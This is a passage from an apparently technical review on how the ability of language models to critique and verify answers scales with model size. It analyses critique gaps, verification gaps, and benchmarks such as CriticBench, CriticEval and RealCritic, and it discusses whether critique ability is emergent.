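Selecting critiques also takes computation, so a fair comparison should give the alternatives the same budget. Writing eight new summaries from scratch and keeping the one with the lowest critiqueability score roughly matched refinement with selected critiques. Writing eight direct refinements and keeping the best may have been better than using critiques at all. OpenAI reported only the more favourable comparison, in which better critiques led to better improvements than worse critiques or none.

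Later work on mathematics found a similar problem in small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with two methods in which a model criticises its answer and tries again. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, repeated sampling did better when given the same amount of compute. Only one comparison included a model with 7 billion parameters, and there the advantage disappeared at that size, which the paper attributes to larger models being better at judging their own work. The result may not apply to summaries. In mathematics, a model can choose the most common final answer from many attempts, but summaries rarely match word for word, so there is usually no most common one to choose.

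### Reusing the data and adding reinforcement learning

Saunders and colleagues released their training data but expected their setup to be hard to replicate, because it needs large models, many human labels and several rounds of training. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) reused the summaries and critiques to train a small critic, T5-large (770 million parameters), to help GPT-3 improve its summaries. They did not change GPT-3 itself, which is more than 200 times larger.

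The critic was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate the labelers' critiques, much as the 2022 models had. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the critic wrote a critique, GPT-3 revised its own summary, and the critic earned a higher reward the more closely the revision matched a human-written summary. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap between the revised summaries and human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

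| What GPT-3 received | Word overlap with human summaries |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction "Improve the answer." | 54.3 |
| A critique from the critic trained by imitation | 53.2 |
| A critique from the critic after reinforcement learning | 55.1 |
| A critique written by a person | 58.3 |

GPT-3 did slightly worse with critiques from the imitation-trained critic than with no critique, and slightly better than with none once the critic had been trained with reinforcement learning. Four of the paper's five similarity measures give this order. Human critiques helped most, so GPT-3 could use good feedback, and the small critic was what limited the results. Many of its critiques of summaries were repetitive or generic, saying that the answer was wrong and needed fixing.

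Akyürek and colleagues also cite the 2022 paper, along with another, for the claim that models below roughly 50 billion parameters can't understand and act on a critique. That number can't come from Saunders and colleagues, who ranked their models by loss and gave no parameter counts. Their results show that refinement worked only for the larger models, but not how many parameters it requires.

The 2022 models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both the generator and the critic were. It might not hold, because a generator rewarded for satisfying labelers may be left mainly with flaws that are hard to notice. Reinforcement learning might improve the critic too, but not necessarily as fast.

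Akyürek and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of the critic's size. They compared critics with between 60 and 770 million parameters on a separate task, in which GPT-3 had to correct plans for everyday activities. Larger critics led to much better plans after reinforcement learning, but there was no similar trend with imitation alone. The 2022 critics did improve with scale through imitation alone, but they learned from thousands of example critiques, while the planning task had only 253 training examples. Because GPT-3 stayed fixed, the planning experiment also doesn't show what happens when the generator improves as well.

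*Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a programming model with 4 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning both to write code and to judge solutions. Practice at judging made it better at writing code. The researchers then had it write 10 solutions to each problem, critique each one 64 times and submit the solution it most often judged correct. This did not improve its results. The critique training had helped the model reason before it answered, but had not helped it pick out the best of its finished answers. The experiment used only one model size, so it does not show whether a larger model with the same training would have done better.

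## Measuring critique and generation on the same scale

One way to put critiques and answers on a common scale is to have a model choose among its own answers, using its judgments or its critiques, and measure the quality of the chosen answers. Generation, judgment and critique are then all scored by answer quality. Even then, which ability improves faster can depend on whether "faster" means adding more percentage points or removing a larger share of the remaining errors.

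### Choosing between two answers

Saunders and colleagues called their version of this method generator-discriminator-critique gaps. The discriminator is the model in its role as a judge of answers. One model fills all three roles and gets a score for each:

1. Generating (G). The model answers each question once. G is the average quality of these answers.
2. Judging (D). The model answers each question twice and estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw. The experimenters keep the answer with the lower estimate, and D is the average quality of the answers they keep.
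3. Critiquing (C). The model answers twice and writes a critique of each answer. A person rates how severe the flaw in each critique is, and an invalid critique counts as the least severe. The experimenters keep the answer with the less severe critique, and C is the average quality of those answers.

The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C. A positive CD gap means that selecting answers using the model's own verdicts yields better answers than selecting them using its critiques, even when a person checks the critiques.

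Suppose again that a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Among pairs of its answers, 36% are both right, 16% are both wrong, and 48% contain one of each. The choice between answers matters only in the mixed pairs. Always choosing the right answer in these would give an accuracy of 36 + 48 = 84%, while choosing at random would give 60%, the same as answering once. If the discriminator chooses correctly in seven of every eight mixed pairs, its accuracy is 78%. If critiques lead to the right choice in three of every four, accuracy is 72%. The GD gap is then 18 points, the GC gap 12 and the CD gap 6.

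Let p be the generator's accuracy and q the share of mixed pairs in which the selector chooses correctly. If all questions are equally hard, the gain over a single answer is

gap = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The gap therefore depends on the generator as well as the discriminator. If the imaginary model's accuracy rose to 90% and its discriminator still chose correctly in seven of eight mixed pairs, the GD gap would fall from 18 points to under 7, because fewer pairs would be mixed. The gap can shrink even when the model gets better at judging.

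The five models that Saunders and colleagues tested produced flawed answers at different rates, which would have affected a direct comparison of the accuracy of verdicts. A discriminator can also score well on single answers just by recognising hard questions, but this doesn't help when it compares two answers to the same question.

### Critiques did not catch up with verdicts

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all, so both verdicts and critiques generally helped pick out better answers. On summarization, both gaps may have grown slightly with scale.

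The CD gap on summarization was also positive and stayed roughly constant as models grew, so larger models came no closer to expressing in their critiques everything that their verdicts reflected. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

Critiques can catch up slightly with verdicts even when the gap in points stays constant. On one quality measure, labelers found no flaw in under 15% of summaries from the weakest models and over 30% from the strongest. By the formula above, mixed pairs would make up about 26% of all pairs at a rate of 15% and 42% at a rate of 30%. If the CD gap stayed the same while mixed pairs became more common, critiques must have come closer to verdicts within those pairs. This applies only to that measure. Saunders and colleagues also used ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons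 between summaries, which do not depend on the share of flawless summaries in the same way.

In further tests on summarization, choosing answers by the discriminator's verdicts again worked better than choosing them by critiques. A person chose better after seeing eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but still not as well as the discriminator. When there were more than two answers to choose from, the gain from using verdicts seemed to grow slightly with model size, while the gain from using critiques did not. Using critiques to choose among eight answers may even have worked less well than using them to choose among four.

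In most of these tests, labelers decided which summary was better, and labelers miss flaws. One test avoided this problem by using pairs of summaries that labelers had written, one honest and one deliberately misleading, so the right choice was known. The largest model wrote several critiques of each summary, scored their helpfulness, and judged the summary by the highest score. Writing more critiques improved its choices, but they were never as good as when it directly estimated whether each summary was flawed. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nit-picking over critiques of serious flaws. If so, a better way to rank critiques might have narrowed the gap.

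Results on the four tasks with known answers were mixed. The CD gap was positive on 3-SAT but negative on addition, alphabetizing and RACE, the reading-comprehension task, so on those three tasks selecting by critique gave better answers than selecting by verdict. The CD gap may have fallen on most of the four tasks as models grew, but it rose on RACE.

### How critiques gain from guessing

The gaps are negative partly because the comparison slightly favours critiques. A person or a program checks each critique and discards the invalid ones, so suggesting a doubtful flaw does the critic little harm. The discriminator's verdicts are not checked in this way.

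On RACE, even random critiques would help a model choose between two responses. When one of a response's two multiple-choice answers is wrong, a random critique identifies the error one time in six, and no critique of a flawless response is valid. Given one flawed and one flawless response, random critiques would identify the flawed one a sixth of the time and the model would guess otherwise, so it would choose correctly 58% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, choosing between two of its responses this way would add 4 points of accuracy.

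Blind guessing almost never works on addition, so it can't explain the negative gap there. But a critic that is unsure between a few digits can still benefit from having its guess checked. Critiques may also do better than verdicts because writing out a critique helps the model reason.

Saunders and colleagues expect the advantage from checking to become small in large models, because recognising a valid critique is much easier than finding one, and a large model should be able to do it without a person's help. If the advantage did shrink with scale, it would have made the smaller models' critiques look better by a larger amount, and the constant CD gap on summarization would hide some progress. The effect on summarization was probably small, because the summaries selected using critiques were about equally good when the researchers replaced the person's ratings with the model's own helpfulness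 scores.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues used a similar idea to study whether models can improve by learning from their own best answers. A generator f writes many answers to each question, and a verifier g scores them. Answers that score below a threshold are discarded. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f)

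J is the average score of the answers, which is their accuracy on tasks with known answers. The generator and verifier can be different models, but the main results are for models that verify their own answers.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the most that the model could have gained there:

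relative gap(f, g) = average over questions of (A′ − A) / (1 − A)

A is the share of the generator's answers to a question that are correct, and A′ is that share after filtering. If filtering raises accuracy on one question from 40% to 52%, the gap is 0.12 and the relative gap is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 94%, the gap is smaller, at 0.04, but the relative gap is larger, at 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40.

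Most of that doubling could happen without any improvement in the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 65% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers to the first question, it keeps 26 of the 40 correct ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 52%. At the same rates, it would keep 58.5 of every 90 correct answers to the second question and 4 of every 10 wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 93.6% and a relative gap of 0.36. The verifier tells right from wrong equally well on both questions, but it has fewer wrong answers to remove on the second.

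When the relative gap rises with scale, verification removes a larger share of the remaining errors, but the verifier hasn't necessarily become better at spotting them. Its acceptance and error detection rates may have stayed the same. Keeping them steady would still be an achievement if a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

### Self-verification across model sizes

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are pre-trained but not trained further to follow instructions. The models came from seven families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. One of the main tests was GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,320 primary-school mathematics problems.

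The models judged their answers in several ways. In multiple-choice verification, the score was the probability a model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought verification, the model wrote a justification of up to 50 words and then a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict. The justification resembled a critique, but only the score or verdict counted.

The table gives results for Qwen-1.5, the family with the most sizes. The gap is in percentage points, and the relative gap is a percentage of the possible gain.

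| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap, written justification and score | Relative gap, written justification and score | Relative gap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 | −15.5 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 | −6.7 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 | 18.7 |

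With a written justification, the relative gap rose from about zero to 15%. Song and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic, though the gap dips between the 4B and 7B models. They conjecture that every tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap within a model family, and that this amount differs between families.

The absolute gap, meaning the percentage points verification added to accuracy, showed no such trend. It was about 2 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and about 2.5 for the largest, with 72 billion. Accuracy before filtering rose by 24 points over the same range.

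Multiple-choice verification made the 14B and 32B models' answers worse, but it helped the 7B and 72B models more than written justifications did. A trend that appears only with some ways of asking is weak evidence about an underlying ability. Different methods also caught different errors. Qwen-2 72B gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three methods used alone, and 3.65 points when an answer had to pass all three. A gap measured with one method may therefore understate what the model can detect.

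Song and colleagues report that the smallest models could not improve their answers in this way. This holds for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but in their full results, multiple-choice verification improved Qwen-2 0.5B by up to 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B by about 2. These two models gained less than a point when they had to write a justification first. They may have been able to detect wrong answers, but not by reasoning in writing first.

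### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues also gave the models 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with a single solution. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.82% of them, and filtering added 16.99 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Large size did not guarantee a gain, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B also did not improve, while the newer Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points.

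The smaller models had few correct solutions to select, which limits the possible gain but doesn't explain why they gained nothing. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the improvement for Qwen-2 72B would mean that it accepted correct solutions about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.09% of the puzzles, and if it had verified its solutions as well as the larger model did, it would have reached about 7%. Instead, its accuracy fell by 0.07 points, so it was no better than chance at recognising its own correct solutions.

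The test of factual knowledge used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark. Generation accuracy within the Qwen-2 family rose from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest, but the gap stayed near zero, with no model in any family gaining as much as one point from filtering.

This result is limited evidence about facts in general. The models judged these answers only by multiple choice, the method that had been unreliable on mathematics. Filtering also can't help on a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. So if a model either knows each fact firmly or doesn't know it at all, its gap will be zero, even if it could easily spot mistakes in someone else's answers.

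### Facts that models have half learned

Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about facts by measuring a different gap. They subtracted the share of questions a model answered correctly from the share of proposed answers it judged correctly. Since the researchers supplied the proposed answers, a model could show a gap on a fact even if it never produced the right answer.

The researchers' 150 invented facts covered six fields, including medicine and politics, and the models never saw the test questions in training. Since models tend to agree with whatever someone proposes, the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also checked that the models hadn't just learned to say yes to the new names, for example by asking whether an invented medicine cures malaria.

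The models learned to judge before they could answer, which opened a gap between the two abilities. This gap generally closed sooner in larger models, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end of training. Judging develops "faster" only in the sense that a model learns it before answering. This doesn't mean that judging improves more than answering as models get larger.

The training loss did not reflect how far a model's judging was ahead of its answering, and could fall smoothly while that gap opened and closed. Two models with similar losses might therefore differ in the size of the gap, which is a reason for caution about ranking models by loss, as the 2022 experiment did.

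Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough to answer as well as they could judge answers. That may be true of the questions the models answered correctly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. For many of the questions it missed, the model may have seen too little about the fact either to answer or to judge an answer.

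### Measurements on post-trained models

Results for base models may not hold for the models people use, which are further trained to follow instructions and often to reason. When Song and colleagues repeated some of their tests on instruction-trained models, the relative gap did not rise consistently with size for Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. It did for Llama-2-Chat, but that comparison included only three models.

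Further training can shrink the gap. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers that had passed the models' own filter. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. A post-trained model may therefore have a small gap because its generator has already improved as much as it can from training on answers its verifier accepts.

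Training a model to verify can also improve its answers directly. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning on verification, and then on writing solutions, reached an accuracy of about 0.38 in competitive programming. A model that trained only on solutions and used a similar number of tokens reached about 0.33. Training on verification may therefore raise both critique and generation scores and leave the gap between them unchanged.

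*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) offers indirect evidence about how verification changes with model size. Its training method uses a model's own verification to help filter out errors. The method improved single-attempt accuracy in Qwen models of every size tested. The share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts also rose clearly at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but results were mixed at 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The paper attributes the larger gains to stronger verification in larger models. But it measures the effect of the whole training procedure, so larger models could also have gained more because they wrote better answers or learned more efficiently.

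Davidson and colleagues provide more direct figures for 2026 models. They put their questions about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers to three sizes of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, and had the models judge both true values and slightly altered ones. The judging score in the table is balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, rescale this score so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect judgment as 100.

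| Model | Answering (%) | Judging (%) | Gap in points | Judging, rescaled | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 28 | 46 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 33 | 26 | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 39 | 39 | −22 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 18 | 66 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 20 | 64 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 31 | 34 | −2 |

Before rescaling, the gap between judging and answering accuracy is widest in the smallest models. This is weak evidence that answering improves faster than judging as models grow, because random guessing alone would produce a gap of about 50 points. It would get half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never name the correct stock price. GPT 5.4 Nano answers nothing correctly, partly because it often declines to answer, and its judgments are worse than guessing, yet it has the largest gap.

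Answering improves more than judging on the raw scores, but judging improves more once its score is rescaled. From Flash Lite to Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering rises by 29 points and judging by 16, or 32 after rescaling. From GPT 5.4 Mini to GPT 5.4, answering rises by 15 points and judging by 10, or 20 after rescaling.

Rescaling makes sense if a model either knows a fact or guesses, because the rescaled score then estimates the share of facts it can recognise. On that assumption, GPT 5.4 recognises about 46% of the facts and recalls 45%, as one would expect if both abilities depend on the same knowledge. But a model may also remember a price only roughly, in which case it can reject a distant wrong value but not a close one. The judging score therefore also depends on how much the researchers altered the values. They changed stock prices by up to 2% and basketball scores by 1 to 10 points.

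When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still recalled the correct answer to 45% of questions. It accepted more true values (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer altered ones (61%, down from 64%), so its judging score rose only from 73% to 75%.

The averages also don't show the gap between judging and answering on facts that a model has partly learned. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 named the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Its judging accuracy was therefore 84%, or 68 after rescaling, still 18 points above its answering accuracy. If it judged a true score and an altered score for one of these games, it would accept only the true one about 70% of the time, only the altered one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

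## Benchmark accuracy by model size and the claim of emergence

Benchmarks with known answers make critics easier to compare, because every critic judges the same answers and a program can mark the verdicts. Luo and colleagues published such a benchmark, CriticBench, in October 2023. Small and medium-sized models did no better than guessing on it, and only the largest model in the main series clearly beat chance. In 2022, by contrast, human raters had seen critiques improve gradually with scale.

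### From 780,000 answers to 3,234

The questions came from three existing test sets: GSM8K (primary-school mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 Python programming problems) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). Google's PaLM-2 models, in five sizes plus a version for code, answered each question 64 or 100 times. Programs marked the answers by comparing them with the known solution or running tests on the code. This produced about 780,000 usable answers.

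Luo and colleagues then looked for answers that would separate strong critics from weak ones. For each question and generator, they picked one correct answer and one convincing wrong one. If 100 attempts at a problem gave the right number 50 times, one wrong number 40 times and another wrong number 10 times, they drew the wrong answer from the 40. For code, they chose wrong programs that passed most of the tests but failed at least one. They favoured longer answers and excluded the two smallest generators, whose answers were very poor.

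The questions also had to be of middling difficulty, which the researchers measured by a correctness rate:

correctness rate = (number of correct answers) / (number of times the most common wrong answer appears)

They kept mathematics problems with a rate between about 0.35 and 1.41. The razor problem in the first section has a rate of 0.93, so PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM-2, gave the right answer slightly less often than its most common wrong answer. For code, they removed only the problems that a generator solved more than half the time, so the hardest problems remained.

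The final benchmark has 1,136 answers in mathematics, 1,082 in code and 1,016 in question answering. Exactly half of the answers in each set are correct, so a critic that guesses at random will be right 50% of the time.

### Only one model clearly above chance

Luo and colleagues tested the base versions of PaLM-2 and two generations of Meta's LLaMA. They gave each model a few marked examples, and the model wrote an analysis of the answer, then a verdict. They averaged the accuracy of the verdicts over eight runs.

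On mathematics and question answering, every model of medium size or smaller scored close to 50%, and only PaLM-2-L did clearly better. On code, even PaLM-2-L reached just 54.14%, the score expected from a critic that recognised the truth in 8% of cases and guessed in the rest. This small lead is less certain than it would be with 1,082 separate problems, because the 1,082 programs answer at most 164 different ones. The researchers expected code to be difficult, since expert programmers also struggle to judge a program without running it.

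They took the results as support for the idea that critique is an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models.

The idea that critique is an emergent ability came from a blog post by Jang (2023), *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?* Jang asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude for a poem that doesn't rhyme, and all three wrote poems that rhymed. When he asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 said that it didn't and wrote a better one, while GPT-3.5 and Claude said that theirs did. GPT-4 also identified its misreading of an altered river-crossing puzzle and its mistake in multiplying two five-digit numbers, but it couldn't correct either answer.

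Jang called these "just a few anecdotal examples" and acknowledged that OpenAI might have used some undisclosed trick in training. The models came from two companies and their sizes were not public, so his comparison couldn't show that size made the difference. The CriticBench results are much better evidence because they come from thousands of answers and from models within one family.

### How steady progress can look sudden

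Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the models. They start by assuming that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But if a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the score is roughly

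accuracy ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table shows both measures for L = 5. Its last column applies the idea to critics, on the assumption that a critic must check five steps correctly to know whether an answer is right, and guesses if it fails at any of them.

| Chance of getting each step right | All five right | Average number wrong | Accuracy of verdicts |
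|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 | 52% |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 | 80% |

The underlying skill improves by the same amount from row to row, but verdict accuracy rises by 6 points and then by 22. A critic with 52% accuracy would also be hard to distinguish from one that guesses, since chance alone typically moves a score on 1,136 answers by about 1.5 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth, and with more test questions even the smallest models were above chance. They also found that over 92% of claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

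A verdict is also all-or-nothing, but Luo and colleagues averaged eight runs, so a critic that came to favour the right verdict slightly more often would score slightly higher. The small number of model sizes is a bigger problem. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as another reason why smooth progress can look abrupt, and the CriticBench jump depends on a single model, PaLM-2-L. Its high score after a flat line could reflect a sudden threshold or a curve that had started to rise somewhere in the unknown size gap between PaLM-2-M and PaLM-2-L.

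Better metrics don't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, measuring both accuracy and the probability the models gave the right option. Both began to improve only after pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether an ability is emergent depends on the task and on how one interprets the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

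The dispute over emergence matters mostly for predicting when models will become useful critics. If the underlying ability improves smoothly with scale, developers could estimate this by measuring small models. Either way, a model with 52% accuracy is of little use as a critic today.

### Other reasons why small models scored near chance

Selecting hard cases lowered the scores. When Luo and colleagues left out the difficulty filter, PaLM-2 critics were more accurate on questions that the model answered with more certainty. Some of the smaller models might therefore have beaten chance on an ordinary sample. The selection can't explain why PaLM-2-L did better than the others, because every critic judged the same answers, but it probably raised the model size at which the ability appeared to emerge.

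Small base models may also have failed to understand the task, which they had to work out from a few examples. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports an argument that many emergent abilities are really a predictable improvement in using such examples. If that is true here, the size curve partly measures how well models learn from a prompt. The scoring rule could hide a failure to understand the task, because the researchers recorded a verdict of "correct" whenever a critic gave no readable verdict. They say this was rare, but a model that never gave a readable verdict would have scored exactly 50%.

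### The Llama-2 family on a second CriticBench

A few months later, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) published a different benchmark, also called *CriticBench*. It has about 3,800 answers from 15 datasets, covering mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic puzzles and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. They tested 17 models, including several whose sizes are public.

They scored verdicts by F1, which combines precision P, the share of rejected answers that are really wrong, with the error detection rate R:

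F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores as percentages for critics given a few examples first. The chat models are the base models with further training on human preferences. Vicuna is another family of models trained to follow instructions.

| Family | Parameters | Answering accuracy (%) | Critique F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | 7B | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama-2 base | 13B | 39.4 | 32.5 |
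| Llama-2 base | 70B | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama-2 chat | 7B | 34.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama-2 chat | 13B | 41.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama-2 chat | 70B | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| Vicuna | 7B | 32.0 | 40.6 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 39.6 | 46.1 |
| Vicuna | 33B | 42.3 | 51.8 |

In the two families trained to follow instructions, F1 rises with each increase in model size. In the Llama-2 base models, it falls and then rises, which would make sense if base models don't reliably follow a few examples.

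Lin and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 50.8 and concluded that models need more than 13 billion parameters to critique better than chance. Mistral-7B is an exception in their own results, with a score of 55.7. The comparison with chance is also misleading, because a critic can get a high F1 score by rejecting every answer. About 52% of the answers are wrong, so by the formula above such a critic would score about 68. Among the models given examples, only GPT-4 scored higher, at 86.0.

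Conversely, F1 can make a small model that rejects few answers look unable to critique. Without examples, Vicuna-13B rejected 22% of the answers and got an F1 of 41.0, apparently well below chance. But if that F1 was calculated over all the answers together, about 69% of its rejections were right and its balanced accuracy was about 57%, which is better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues found that critique and answering improved at almost the same rate across all 17 models. This would be important evidence on whether critics can keep up with generators if the scores were directly comparable, but critique was measured by F1 and answering by accuracy. The result also varies between model families. From the smallest to the largest Llama-2 chat model, both scores rose by about 17 points, while in the base models answering rose by 24 and critique by 11. Critique scores were higher than answering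 scores in mathematics and code, and lower in the algorithmic tasks.

### Grading what the critique says

Both versions of CriticBench score only the verdict. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people judge the quality of the critiques on the second CriticBench. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of those right verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a poor critique. In another 14.6% of cases, the critique was good but ended in the wrong verdict.

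*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests critics on both the critique they write of an answer and the quality score they give it. Its nine tasks include translation, summarization, chat, mathematics and code. GPT-4 grades the text of each critique from 1 to 10, using a reference critique that counts as 8. The critics' quality scores are compared with human ones by rank correlation, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

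| Model | Parameters | Text of critiques (1–10) | Agreement of scores with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Chat | 7B | 4.05 | −8 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Chat | 14B | 4.81 | 14 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Chat | 72B | 5.57 | 43 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 5.20 | 49 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 6.03 | 59 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 7B | 3.44 | 21 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 13B | 3.70 | 31 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | 4.12 | 33 |
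| GPT-3.5-turbo | not published | 5.21 | 51 |
| GPT-4-turbo | not published | 7.84 | 64 |

The written critiques improved with every increase in model size. The Qwen models are the most interesting case for the emergence dispute because their critiques improved by 0.76 at each step, but their quality scores agreed with human scores only in the largest model. Someone who saw only the agreement results could easily have concluded that critique ability emerges between 14 and 72 billion parameters. The Llama-2 models show no such threshold, since even the smallest model's scores agreed with human scores to some extent.

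A grade of 4 doesn't mean that the critique found a real flaw, and GPT-4 may give some credit for vague but sensible comments. When GPT-4 had the reference critiques, its grades had a correlation of 66 with human grades, compared with 79 for the average human. Without them, the correlation dropped to 47. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques before human experts revised them, so the grades may favour GPT-4-turbo's own critiques. This matters less for comparisons within the other model families.

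The benchmark results may also explain why the human-rated curve of 2022 was smoother. Across all the models that Lan and colleagues tested, critiques scored an average of 4.76 for summaries, 3.55 for written mathematical solutions and 2.77 for code without execution results. The 2022 experiment mainly used summaries, where a critic can succeed by pointing out any one of several flaws. Its models had also learned from thousands of example critiques, while the 2023 base models saw only a handful. Because the two curves differ in task, training and scoring, they don't contradict each other.

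### Judging a critique by the correction

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests critics differently. The critic must also correct the answer, and it earns credit only if the corrected answer is right. About half the original answers are right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

| Model | Answering directly (%) | Correct after critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 55.8 |
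| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 58.7 |

The benchmark doesn't compare different sizes of model within a family, but it shows that models that answer better aren't always better critics. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 ranked first at answering but only third at critiquing. Four of the six models got fewer questions right after critiquing someone else's answer than when they answered directly. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, was the best critic, although its direct answers were about average.

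Correcting an answer is stronger evidence of critique ability than judging it right or wrong, because it is hard to reach the right answer by luck. But a critic could ignore the given answer and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and checked the outputs to limit this, though no such check can fully separate finding a mistake from knowing the solution.

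### Newer small models against older large ones

The size at which models begin to critique well has changed. Mistral-7B scored 55.7 on the second CriticBench, while the Llama-2 base model with 70 billion parameters scored 52.5. On CriticEval, Mistral-7B's critiques were graded 4.70 and those of Llama-2-70B-Chat 4.12. InternLM2-7B scored higher still, matching GPT-3.5-turbo. These models had a tenth of the parameters of the Llama-2 models they beat, so their advantage must have come from differences in data, training or design.

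Comparisons at a fixed size show the effect of later training more directly. At 70 billion parameters, the Llama-2 chat model had an F1 about 7 points higher than the base model's, although its accuracy in answering questions was 4 points lower. Training on critiques had less consistent effects. Lan and colleagues tested three 13-billion-parameter models trained this way, and only one, Auto-J, beat Llama-2-70B-Chat on both the text of its critiques and its quality scores.

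Training data that improves a model's answers may do little for its critiques. Microsoft's Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained partly on synthetic textbooks and exercises. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it answered 45.2% of questions correctly, more than Llama-2-13B, but its critique F1 was only 25.8. The low score may again mean that the model rarely rejected answers.

In the more recent and harder olympiad mathematics test by Pandit and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B marked individual steps much better than GPT-4.1, a later model than any in the 2023 benchmark. Small models that reason at length can therefore outperform well-known general models from after 2023, at least in mathematics. This doesn't show how a small 2026 model would compare with PaLM-2-L on the original CriticBench.

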